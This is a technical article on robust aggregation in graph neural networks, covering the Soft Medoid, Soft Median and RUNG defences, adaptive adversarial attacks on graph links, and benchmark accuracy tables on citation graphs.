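An attacker who adds a link to $v$ adds a value to that mean. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, therefore treated false links as outliers in a sample, which is contamination in the classical sense. The match is imperfect because the attacker can only link to existing nodes and so can't make a value arbitrarily large. But a capable attacker will pick nodes that are very different from the true neighbours. In one attacked neighbourhood that they plotted, about 25% outliers were enough to pull the mean outside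 the region that the clean neighbours span.

### The Soft Medoid

The obvious remedy is to replace the mean with a median. For vectors, one version takes the median of each coordinate separately. Another uses the medoid, the input vector with the smallest total distance to the others.

Neither suits gradient descent. The medoid's output is a copy of one neighbour, so the gradient reaches only that neighbour. If a small change in the weights makes a different neighbour the most central, the output jumps. The medoid also discards most of the clean information. On Cora ML, a citation graph of fewer than 3,000 machine learning papers, a network with medoid aggregation reached a clean accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 83.5% for the same architecture with ordinary averaging. Geisler and colleagues (2020) also tried a differentiable median and a classical estimator for multivariate data, and found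 both too slow to run at every aggregation step.

Their Soft Medoid keeps every neighbour but gives central ones more weight:

$$t(\mathbf x_1,\dots,\mathbf x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\mathbf x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{-D_i/T}}{\sum_q e^{-D_q/T}},\qquad D_i=\sum_{j=1}^n\lVert\mathbf x_j-\mathbf x_i\rVert .$$

$D_i$ is the total distance from neighbour $i$ to the others, and the temperature $T$ sets how steeply the weights fall as $D_i$ grows. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the medoid, the neighbour with the smallest $D_i$. As $T$ grows without limit, the weights become equal and the result is the mean. At temperatures in between, the formula is smooth, so gradients can reach all the neighbours. The graph version also multiplies the weights by the link weights $A_{vu}$ and rescales the result to keep the original total weight.

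Suppose a node has five neighbours, each described by a single number, with equal link weights and the node itself left out. Three are clean, with values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker has added the other two, both with the value 5. The total distances are 8.5, 8.2 and 8.1 for the clean neighbours and 12 for each adversarial one. At $T=1$, each adversarial neighbour gets a weight of 0.8%, and the Soft Medoid is 1.07. The table shows the results at other temperatures and when the attacker picks more distant neighbours.

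| Aggregation | Both outliers at 5 | Both at 13 | Both at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ($T\to\infty$) | 2.60 | 5.80 | 20.60 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=10$ | 2.26 | 3.05 | 1.25 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Medoid ($T\to0$) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

At $T=10$, the damage peaks when the outliers are at about 13 and shrinks as they move farther away. The Soft Medoid behaves like a redescending estimator in this respect, so an attacker who knows the temperature will choose neighbours at a moderate distance.

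### What the breakdown theorem covers

Geisler and colleagues (2020) prove that, for $n$ neighbours, the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of $\frac1n\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\rfloor$ at every finite temperature. This tends to one half, the best possible value, as $n$ grows. With five neighbours it is three fifths, so it takes at least three outliers to move the output arbitrarily far.

A simplified case shows why. Put all the clean neighbours at zero and $m$ outliers together at distance $p$. A clean neighbour then has a total distance of $mp$ and an outlier has $(n-m)p$, so the ratio of an outlier's weight to a clean neighbour's is

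$$e^{-(n-2m)\,p/T}.$$

If the clean neighbours are in the majority, $n-2m$ is positive, so the outlier's weight shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows. Its value grows only linearly, so its contribution vanishes. With unequal link weights, the false links must instead have less total weight than the true ones.

The theorem holds even at temperatures where the Soft Medoid is practically a mean, so it gives little information about how robust a particular layer is. In the example, the largest shift that two outliers can cause is finite at every $T$ but grows roughly in proportion to $T$. In the experiments, a GCN with Soft Medoid aggregation at $T=50$ scored almost the same as an ordinary GCN on the measure of certified robustness described below (1.86 versus 1.84).

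A clean majority is also hard to guarantee in sparse graphs. The average node in Cora ML has about four links, so a handful of false ones can outnumber the true ones. The Soft Medoid therefore performs best when combined with graph diffusion convolution (GDC), a preprocessing step that replaces a node's direct links with weighted links to the nodes that a random walk from it visits most often. On Cora ML the network keeps up to 64 of these links per node, which gives each aggregation a much larger sample.

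### The Soft Median

Computing all pairwise distances makes the Soft Medoid's cost quadratic in the number of neighbours. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced it with the Soft Median, which takes the coordinate-wise median $\bar{\mathbf x}$ and weights each neighbour in proportion to

$$e^{-\lVert\mathbf x_i-\bar{\mathbf x}\rVert/(T\sqrt d)},$$

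where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This amounts to a single reweighting step of the kind used in IRLS, starting from the median and with a redescending weight. In the five-neighbour example with the outliers at 5, it also gives 1.07 at $T=1$. The limits are similar to before: the mean at infinite temperature, and at zero temperature the neighbour closest to the coordinate-wise median. The breakdown point is the same too. As long as most neighbours are clean, each coordinate of $\bar{\mathbf x}$ stays within the range of the clean values, so a distant outlier is also distant from $\bar{\mathbf x}$ and loses its weight.

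The amount of computation now grows linearly with the number of neighbours for a moderate $d$. The Soft Median ran on a citation graph with 111 million papers when combined with PPRGo, an architecture that needs only one aggregation step.

### The original results

Geisler and colleagues (2020) focused on certified robustness. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. The resulting proof applies to the vote, not the underlying network. Their summary score, the accumulated certificate, adds up the shares of nodes with provably correct predictions over all combinations of added and deleted links. They trained two-layer networks with 20 labelled nodes per class and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The table gives their results on Cora ML. Its third column gives the average number of added links that the certificate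 covers for a correct prediction.

| Aggregation | Accumulated certificate | Added links covered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| GDC, ordinary averaging | 1.98 | 0.25 | 83.5% |
| GDC, coordinate-wise median | 2.38 | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| GDC, medoid | 4.05 | 0.73 | 72.4% |
| GDC, Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 4.31 | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| GDC, Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 5.07 | 0.79 | 79.5% |
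| GDC, Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 5.60 | 0.89 | 77.0% |

Diffusion alone barely helps, so the gain comes from the aggregation or from combining it with diffusion. The Soft Medoid triples the GCN's score, but even at the best setting, the guarantee covers less than one added link on average. Robustness falls again below a temperature of about 0.2, perhaps because the layer then uses only one neighbour.

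The Soft Medoid was also slower. With diffusion, a training epoch on Cora ML took 211 milliseconds using the Soft Medoid and 7 using ordinary averaging. It was less robust than the GCN to changes in the nodes' features, as opposed to their links. The Soft Median later matched the Soft Medoid's certified score of 5.7 on Cora ML with a clean accuracy of 83.3%, so the loss of accuracy on this graph was not inherent in the approach. On arXiv, a graph of 169,000 papers, the Soft Median with diffusion had clean accuracy four points lower than a GCN's.

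Both papers also report attacks, and most of those on whole graphs were transfer attacks, in which the attacker finds harmful links using an ordinary GCN and then applies the altered graph to the defended network. When 10% of the links in Cora ML were altered this way, accuracy fell to 64.5% for the GCN and 75.2% for the Soft Median network. This test shows that the defence withstands links chosen to harm a different model.

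### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Researchers on image classifiers already distrusted such tests. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences and found that seven could be broken because they relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking.

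The usual attack computes the gradient, which measures how the model's loss changes with each part of the input, and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless without removing the harmful inputs. GNNGuard, a defence for graph networks, deletes any link between nodes whose descriptions have a cosine similarity below 0.1. For a candidate link with a similarity of 0.05, a slight change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack skips the link. A link with a similarity of 0.15 may still pass the filter and do harm.

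Graph networks pose a further difficulty because a link either exists or doesn't, so an attacker can't change it slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this by letting every possible link take a value between 0 and 1. It follows the gradient and scales the changes back to the permitted budget after each step. The attacker then treats the final values as probabilities, samples ordinary graphs from them, and keeps the most damaging one. Poisoning is harder because the altered graph also changes the training, so the attacker has to compute gradients through the training steps.

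Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, set out a method for designing an adaptive attack in six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates and which part of it provides the protection.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses with attacks that need no gradients, or with altered graphs that harmed similar models.
3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defended model itself, starting with a cheap one.
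4. Repair the gradients. Where a component blocks or distorts them, use a smooth substitute during the search, but measure the damage on the complete, original defence.
5. Choose an attack objective that matches the goal.
6. Tune the attack's settings, such as its step size, as carefully as one would tune a model.

The objective in step 5 strongly affects how much damage the attack does. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the predicted probability of the correct class falls, even after a node is misclassified, so an attack that maximises it can use most of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues (2021) found that a greedy attack on a GCN reduced accuracy twice as much when its loss counted only correctly classified nodes.

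### Seven defences under attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences, grouped them by approach and, before running any experiments, chose seven to attack, usually the most cited in each group. They left out adversarial training, partly because attacking it through poisoning would take a lot of computation. Simon Geisler, who led the work on both the Soft Medoid and the Soft Median, is a joint first author of the study, so its test of the Soft Median was not independent.

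| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between nodes with dissimilar features | Considers only links that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the graph to its 50 strongest patterns | Favours links that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph during training | Searches against several trained copies at once |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly thinned features and asks for consistent predictions | Holds the randomness fixed and starts from a graph that harmed ProGNN |
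| GNNGuard | Reweights links by the similarity of the nodes' descriptions | Restores the gradients that the filter blocks |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as distributions and downweights uncertain features | Needs little change |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Combines the Soft Median with diffusion | Measures distances to all nodes, so that every possible link has a gradient |

The attacker knew the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. The tests covered evasion and poisoning, each in a global form, which alters the graph to cause as many errors as possible, and a local form, which targets a single node. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the links, and local attacks could change up to twice as many links as the target node had. The graphs were Cora ML and Citeseer, both citation graphs, with five random splits of each. To be fair to the defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences'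 settings for robustness against the new attacks, and did the same for the undefended GCN.

For global attacks, the main measure is the area between the accuracy curves of a graph network and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as the budget grows. The MLP is an ordinary network that sees each node's features but ignores the links. Changing the links cannot affect its accuracy, so once a graph network falls below it, discarding the graph would be the better defence. For local attacks, the measure is the area under the curve showing the share of target nodes that remain correctly classified.

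The adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attack, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. SVD-GCN did worst. Changing 2% of the links in Cora ML brought its accuracy below 24%. SVD-GCN removes the weaker patterns in a graph because its designers had noticed that a common attack mainly disturbs those. The adaptive attack uses the stronger patterns instead, mostly by adding links to nodes that already have many. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and the one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

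Only GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage over the GCN in some settings, and it was smaller than their designers had reported.

### How much of the Soft Median's advantage survived

Geisler and colleagues (2021) had already attacked their own defence directly, which was unusual for graph networks at the time. Their results on Cora ML give the clearest numerical comparison. In each case, the attacker changes 10% of the links using a memory-saving version of PGD.

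| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack transferred from a GCN | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| GDC, ordinary averaging | 84.2% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| GDC, Soft Median | 82.4% | 75.2% | 69.0% |

Switching to a direct attack cuts the Soft Median's lead over the GCN by about half, from 10.7 points to 5.5. At a budget of 5%, the lead falls from 6.4 points to 3.1. Even a direct attack that is too weak can make a network look more robust than it is. Under a greedy direct attack, which never revises its earlier choices, the Soft Median network had 74.9% accuracy with 10% of the links changed, 13 points ahead of the GCN.

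The Soft Median network's lead over the GCN widens again at larger budgets. With half as many changes as there are links, it classifies 56.4% of the nodes correctly, compared with 30.9% for the GCN. But diffusion with ordinary averaging reaches 45.7%, so more than half of that lead comes from the diffusion. The comparison also matters less at this budget, because an MLP gets around 60% on Cora ML without using the links.

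The re-test lowered the estimate of the Soft Median's robustness further. It also tuned the GCN, which made the baseline stronger, so the true lead at a 10% budget is probably below 5.5 points. The re-test may still have overestimated the Soft Median's robustness in the local setting. The strongest local attack on most models was a brute-force search that tries every possible change near the target. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run it on Soft-Median-GDC because recomputing the diffusion each time would have taken too much computation. An attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness. Many researchers have spent years attacking the GCN, so its estimate is likely to be closer to the truth than those for the defences.

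The links changed in the attacks suggest that the Soft Median filters outliers. Attacks on the Soft Median joined nodes of the same class more often than attacks on a GCN did, and the local attacks selected nodes with more similar features, presumably to avoid losing weight as outliers. This is the moderate-distance strategy from the five-neighbour example. Attacks on the Soft Median also deleted more links than attacks on most other models. Deletion works because it reduces the clean majority. In the example, removing one of the three clean neighbours leaves two clean and two false ones.

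The evidence most favourable to the Soft Median comes from much larger graphs than the re-test covered. On the graph of 111 million papers, Geisler and colleagues (2021) attacked individual nodes directly, with the number of link changes capped at a quarter of each target's links. The attack changed the prediction for 92.5% of the targets when PPRGo used ordinary averaging and for 32.5% when it used the Soft Median. On Cora ML the corresponding rates were 31.7% and 20.8%. The gap on the large graph is too wide to dismiss, but the test covered 40 target nodes and the defence's own designers carried out the attack.

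Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A model that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness, since the attack designed for a particular model was the strongest in 15 of 16 comparisons. SVD-GCN would have partly passed a version of the test that left out the graphs made for it. Later work has adopted the stricter standard of using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the model being tested. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) introduces RUNG, a network intended to remove the bias towards outliers that median-like (ℓ1) aggregation retains. The paper reports both local and global adaptive attacks and includes an MLP for comparison. On Citeseer, a local attack with a budget of 20% of the target's links reduced a GCN's accuracy from 79.3% to 44.7%, well below the MLP's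 69.3%.

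## Graph aggregation that discards distant neighbours

RUNG goes further than the Soft Median by giving no weight to neighbours that are dissimilar enough. Zhichao Hou, Ruiqi Feng, Tyler Derr and Xiaorui Liu presented it at NeurIPS 2024 in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. The paper begins with attacks on a range of graph networks, made by changing the links of individual target nodes. The Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN lost accuracy at about the same rate, even though their architectures are quite different, and did clearly better than the other defences. But as the attacker's budget grew, all three became less accurate than an MLP, which ignores the links.

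On Cora ML, when an attacker changed half as many links as the target node had, accuracy fell to 62.7% for the Soft Median, 60.7% for TWIRLS and 12.0% for a GCN. The MLP stayed at 72.6%. When the attacker changed twice as many links as the node had, accuracy fell to 8.7% for the Soft Median and 12.0% for TWIRLS. Hou and colleagues attacked the Soft Median and TWIRLS directly. They could not see how to attack ElasticGNN directly because of the way it represents links, so they tested it on graphs from attacks on other models. The evidence that ElasticGNN belongs in the group is therefore weaker.

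### Three networks and one smoothing problem

TWIRLS and ElasticGNN both treat aggregation as an optimisation problem over the whole graph. Each node $i$ starts with a description $\mathbf f_i^{(0)}$, which the network computes from the node's own features. The network then looks for new descriptions $\mathbf f_i$ that stay close to the initial ones but differ little between linked nodes. Written side by side with the problem that the Soft Median approximately solves, the objectives are

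$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Soft Median:}\quad & \min_{\mathbf f_i}\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\lVert\mathbf f_i-\mathbf f_j\rVert_1\\
\text{TWIRLS:}\quad & \min_{\mathbf F}\ \sum_i\lVert\tilde{\mathbf f}_i-\tilde{\mathbf f}_i^{(0)}\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\lVert\tilde{\mathbf f}_i-\tilde{\mathbf f}_j\rVert_2\\
\text{ElasticGNN:}\quad & \min_{\mathbf F}\ \tfrac12\sum_i\lVert\mathbf f_i-\mathbf f_i^{(0)}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\lVert\tilde{\mathbf f}_i-\tilde{\mathbf f}_j\rVert_p+\lambda_2\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\lVert\tilde{\mathbf f}_i-\tilde{\mathbf f}_j\rVert_2^2 .
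\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of links, and a tilde marks a node's description rescaled according to its number of links (TWIRLS and ElasticGNN use slightly different scalings). The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is ordinary length, and $p$ is 1 or 2. With $p=2$ and $\lambda_2=0$, the ElasticGNN problem is the same as the TWIRLS problem except for the scaling.

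All three use an unsquared penalty on the distance between linked nodes. Hou and colleagues call all such penalties ℓ1-based. The smoothing in a GCN corresponds to a squared distance, so a neighbour's influence on a node grows without limit as the two become less similar.

The architectures look different because they use different solvers. *Graph Neural Networks Inspired by Classical Iterative Algorithms* (2021), which introduced TWIRLS, unrolls IRLS, usually with a single reweighting layer between two equal blocks of ordinary propagation. *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021) unrolls a method that handles the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties together, and its experiments suggest that the two complement each other.

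The common description is only approximate. The Soft Median has no term that ties a node to its initial description, and its exponential weights already fall towards zero for distant neighbours. Its only ℓ1 estimate is the median from which it measures distances. TWIRLS can also use penalties other than a plain distance. In the experiments of *Implicit vs Unfolded Graph Neural Networks* (2021), its reweighting comes from a truncated penalty, which stops growing at some distance. The ℓ1 account fits the default version of TWIRLS that Hou and colleagues tested, and they included a thresholded variant as a separate baseline.

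### How bounded pulls add up

An unsquared distance caps the pull of each link but never lets it fall. Take a node whose initial description is the number 0, and suppose its only links are $m$ false ones to nodes at a distant value $x$. Leaving out the scaling, the node's new description minimises

$$\lambda f^2+m\,\lvert f-x\rvert ,$$

and the solution is $f=m/(2\lambda)$ until $f$ reaches $x$. Each false link moves the node by another $1/(2\lambda)$, however far away the false neighbour is. This is the estimation bias that Hou and colleagues blame for the collapse at large budgets.

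The same effect is well known in ℓ1-penalised regression, where the penalty replaces a coefficient $\beta$ with $\mathrm{sign}(\beta)\max(\lvert\beta\rvert-\lambda,0)$. This usefully removes small coefficients, but it also shrinks every large one by $\lambda$.

A high breakdown point doesn't rule out such a bias, because it only guarantees that the shift stays finite. The 2020 NeurIPS meta-review of the Soft Medoid paper by Geisler and colleagues recorded this objection. One reviewer pointed out that the analysis showed that the aggregate is hard to push to infinity, but not that small changes to the input leave it nearly unchanged.

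To illustrate the bias, Hou and colleagues estimated a mean from simulated two-dimensional data. They drew clean points from a Gaussian centred on (0, 0) with variance 1 in each coordinate and outliers from one centred on (8, 8) with variance 0.5. Outliers made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the sample. The ordinary mean moved far towards the outliers. The ℓ1 estimate, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the sample, moved much less, but its error grew with the share of outliers. An estimate based on the minimax concave penalty (MCP) stayed close to the mean of the clean points at all three proportions.

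In one dimension, we can calculate how fast the bias grows with contamination. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the values are outliers far to the right of a standard Gaussian sample. The median $m$ then satisfies $(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(m)=\tfrac12$, where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of clean values below $m$. It is off by 0.22 standard deviations at 15% contamination, 0.57 at 30% and 1.34 at 45%.

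The simulation is a favourable case for the MCP because the two centres lie 11.3 standard deviations apart, far enough for a wide range of thresholds to separate the groups. When outliers made up more than half of the sample, the MCP estimate moved to their centre, as expected of any estimator that follows the majority.

### The MCP objective and its weights

RUNG keeps the smoothing problem and changes the penalty. With $d_i$ for the number of links of node $i$, it minimises

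$$\mathcal H(\mathbf F)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\lVert\mathbf f_i-\mathbf f_i^{(0)}\rVert_2^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\Big\lVert\frac{\mathbf f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{\mathbf f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\rho_\gamma(y)=y-y^2/(2\gamma)$ for $y<\gamma$ and $\gamma/2$ beyond. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the penalty becomes the plain distance again.

To find the IRLS weights, treat the penalty as a function of the squared difference $v=y^2$. Its slope is

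$$W=\frac{d\rho_\gamma}{d(y^2)}=\frac{\rho_\gamma'(y)}{2y}=\begin{cases}\dfrac12\Big(\dfrac1y-\dfrac1\gamma\Big) & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y\ge\gamma .\end{cases}$$

This slope never increases with $y$, so the penalty is concave in $v$ and lies below each of its tangents. A tangent in $v$ is a quadratic in $y$, which is the upper bound that IRLS needs, and its slope $W_{ij}$ becomes the weight of the link. (Hou and colleagues give the layer both with and without the factor ½, which only rescales $\lambda$.)

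The pull of a link is $\rho_\gamma'(y)=1-y/\gamma$, compared with a constant 1 for the plain distance. With $\gamma=3$, a link keeps two thirds of its pull when its nodes differ by 1, one third when they differ by 2, and none when they differ by 3 or more. In the earlier example with $m$ false neighbours, the node would stay at 0 if it starts at least $\gamma$ away from them. "Unbiased" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement, because false neighbours closer than $\gamma$ still pull on the node.

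### The quasi-Newton layer

For fixed weights, the remaining problem is an ordinary quadratic one. Plain IRLS, as Hou and colleagues set it up, takes one gradient step on it and then recomputes the weights. The objective is sure not to rise if the step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta\le\big\lVert\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf q)-\mathbf W\odot\tilde{\mathbf A}+\lambda\mathbf I\big\rVert_2^{-1},\qquad q_i=\frac1{d_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}W_{ij},$$

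where $\tilde{\mathbf A}$ is the matrix with entries $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$ for linked nodes, $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and the norm is the largest eigenvalue. This limit depends on the graph and changes at every layer as the weights change.

The permitted step can also be very small, since $W$ grows like $1/(2y)$ as the difference $y$ between two neighbours shrinks. If a node has four neighbours and differs from one of them by only 0.01, then with $\gamma=3$ that link alone has a weight of about 50 and contributes 12.5 to $q_i$. This limits the step to at most 0.08 for every node in the graph, although a node whose neighbours all differ from it by about 1 could take a step more than ten times as long. Short steps waste layers, and in the experiments long ones made the algorithm unstable.

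Newton's method avoids the choice of a step size by dividing the gradient by the curvature, but this would require inverting a matrix with one row per node. RUNG keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, $2(q_i+\lambda)$, which it can invert entry by entry. The update becomes

$$\mathbf f_i^{(k+1)}=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}W_{ij}^{(k)}\frac{\mathbf f_j^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}+\lambda\,\mathbf f_i^{(0)}}{\displaystyle\frac1{d_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}W_{ij}^{(k)}+\lambda} .$$

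In effect, each node now has its own step size. Hou and colleagues prove that this update never raises $\mathcal H$ for penalties whose weights do not increase with $y$. (The printed theorem says "non-decreasing", evidently a slip, because the proof needs the opposite and the MCP satisfies it.)

Each update serves as one layer. The network applies an MLP to each node's own features and then runs ten of these layers, with no learned matrices in between. With a squared penalty, all the weights equal 1 and the result is APPNP, an existing network. With the plain distance as the penalty, the network is RUNG-ℓ1, which is otherwise identical to RUNG.

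If all of a node's neighbours are farther than $\gamma$ from it, the sums in the update vanish and the node keeps its initial description. RUNG then classifies the node from its own features alone, as an MLP does.

### Accuracy under direct attack

Hou and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, computing each attack on the defended model itself. They trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives accuracy on the target nodes in Cora ML. The budget is the number of changed links as a share of the target's original links. TWIRLS-T is the thresholded variant of TWIRLS.

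| Network | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% |
| TWIRLS | 83.3% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| TWIRLS-T | 82.0% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 40.7% |
| RUNG-ℓ1 | 84.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 14.0% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

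The comparison between RUNG-ℓ1 and RUNG is the best evidence for the bias explanation, since they differ only in the penalty. At the largest budget, the MCP raises accuracy from 14.0% to 69.3% without lowering clean accuracy. The thresholded TWIRLS also does much better than the plain one. At a budget of 20%, however, RUNG leads RUNG-ℓ1 by less than three points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of about seven points across splits.

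Global attacks give steadier numbers. Here the budget is a share of all links.

| Network | Cora ML, clean | 10% | 20% | 40% | Citeseer, clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| GCN | 85.0% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 48.4% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 74.6% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 51.9% |
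| RUNG-ℓ1 | 85.8% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 59.8% | 75.5% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 53.9% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 75.7% | 71.8% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 67.6% | 65.3% |

On Cora ML, RUNG and the Soft Median are equally accurate at an attack budget of 10%, and RUNG is more accurate only at larger budgets. By 40%, its accuracy has fallen to that of the MLP, and on Citeseer this happens at 20%. The fallback to a node's own features probably explains much of why RUNG's accuracy levels off. RUNG avoids the collapse that ℓ1 methods suffer at large budgets, but it benefits from an attacked graph over a narrower range of budgets than its lead over other graph networks suggests.

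The paper claims an improvement over all baselines across various budgets, but the local attacks on Citeseer are an exception. At budgets of 20% and 50%, RUNG-ℓ1 reached 75.3% and 73.3%, while RUNG reached 70.7% and 69.3%. At a budget of 200%, RUNG-ℓ1 fell to 26.0%, while RUNG still reached 61.3%. When few links are false, cutting neighbours off can evidently remove more useful than harmful information.

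The tuning also favours RUNG somewhat. Hou and colleagues chose its $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to maximise robustness while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point, but they took the settings specific to the other defences from the original papers.

RUNG's advantage carries over to other kinds of attack:

- On the larger arXiv graph, a global attack on 10% of the links left RUNG with 61.2%, the Soft Median with 50.1% and a GCN with 41.8%. Clean accuracy was 70.2%, about one point below the Soft Median's.
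- Poisoning 40% of the links in Citeseer left RUNG with 69.7% and the Soft Median with 51.2%. On Cora ML the gap was six points, and RUNG-ℓ1 was slightly better at budgets of 5% and 10%.
- An attack that added 100 new nodes to Citeseer reduced RUNG to 51.1%, RUNG-ℓ1 to 39.2% and a GCN to 28.1%.

Adversarial training made RUNG more robust than its robust layer did alone. On Cora ML, it raised accuracy at a 20% attack budget from 71.8% to 77.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

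### Threshold, backbone and running time

The threshold $\gamma$ is the most important setting. A smaller value cuts more links, which improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy. Hou and colleagues used $\gamma=3$ for all budgets, although about 0.5 worked better for budgets of 20% or more. Three to five layers were enough for reasonably good accuracy.

RUNG's results depend as much on the separation between the MLP and the aggregation layers as on the penalty. When Hou and colleagues put the same weights into a GCN, which multiplies the descriptions by a learned matrix in every layer, accuracy on Cora ML at a 40% budget fell from 65.1% to 56.5%, below the Soft Median's 58.1%. A learned matrix changes the distances between nodes, so a false neighbour that stands out in one layer may not stand out in the next. The correlation of these distances between layers was about four times lower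 in the GCN.

In theory, RUNG's computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, links and features, as it does for a GCN. Hou and colleagues report no measured times. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on Cora took 131 seconds for RUNG and 5 seconds for ElasticGNN. On PubMed, a citation graph of about 20,000 papers, training took 71 minutes for RUNG and 9 seconds for ElasticGNN. The constant factor that the theory leaves out is evidently large, at least in that implementation.

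### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can choose false neighbours close enough to keep their influence. In the earlier example, a node has three clean neighbours at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two false ones. With $\gamma=1$ and no tie to an initial description, false neighbours at 5 have no influence on the MCP estimate, which is 1.0, while the median is 1.1. If the attacker instead finds two nodes at 1.5, both estimates are 1.1, so MCP has no advantage over the median.

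Attacks on RUNG linked nodes that differed less from each other than the nodes linked in attacks on other networks. This supports the claim that RUNG forces the attacker into less damaging choices, and also shows that such choices exist.

Zero weights also complicate the evaluation because they remove gradients, as GNNGuard's filter does. A candidate link between nodes that differ by more than $\gamma$ could become harmful once other changes bring them closer together, but a gradient-based attack can barely detect this. Hou and colleagues largely followed the PGD procedure of Mujkanovic and colleagues and describe no extra step to deal with the lost gradients, such as using a smooth substitute for the MCP during the search.

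The direct attack still seems to have worked reasonably well. It did more damage than attacks transferred from other models, which would be unexpected if its gradients were useless. At a 40% budget on Cora ML, RUNG's accuracy was 77.9% under an attack transferred from a GCN and 65.1% under the direct attack. Hou and colleagues also tried transfers from every other baseline, and all were weaker than the direct attack.

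With $\gamma=0.5$, RUNG kept more than 70% accuracy on Cora even when the changes amounted to 50% or 60% of the links. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the nodes' own features. The result calls for caution, though, because a small threshold also produces more zero weights, which may have left the attack with less gradient to follow. An attack with a smoothed penalty would help distinguish the two explanations.

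The penalty is also non-convex, so the layers may not reach the lowest value of $\mathcal H$, even though they never raise it. The result depends on the starting point. RUNG starts from descriptions that the MLP computes without the links, so an attacker can alter them by changing a node's features but not by changing links alone. If the altered description is further than $\gamma$ from those of all the true neighbours, RUNG discards the neighbours and keeps the corrupted description. With an ℓ1 method, the neighbours would still pull it back towards theirs.

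### Dissimilar neighbours and independent tests

Discarding dissimilar neighbours makes sense in citation graphs, where linked papers mostly share a topic. Researchers call such graphs homophilic. In heterophilic graphs, linked nodes often belong to different classes, so a dissimilar neighbour may be genuine and informative. Hou and colleagues tested mainly homophilic graphs and left heterophilic ones to future work.

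Ngo and colleagues included RUNG in a benchmark with both homophilic and heterophilic graphs. They attacked sets of 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly and measured how many it then misclassified. On the homophilic graphs, changing one link per target made RUNG misclassify an average of 18.75% of the targets, compared with 23.35% for ElasticGNN. With five changes per target, the rates were 33.21% and 43.88%. RUNG's averages exclude PubMed, where its runs exceeded the 120-hour limit.

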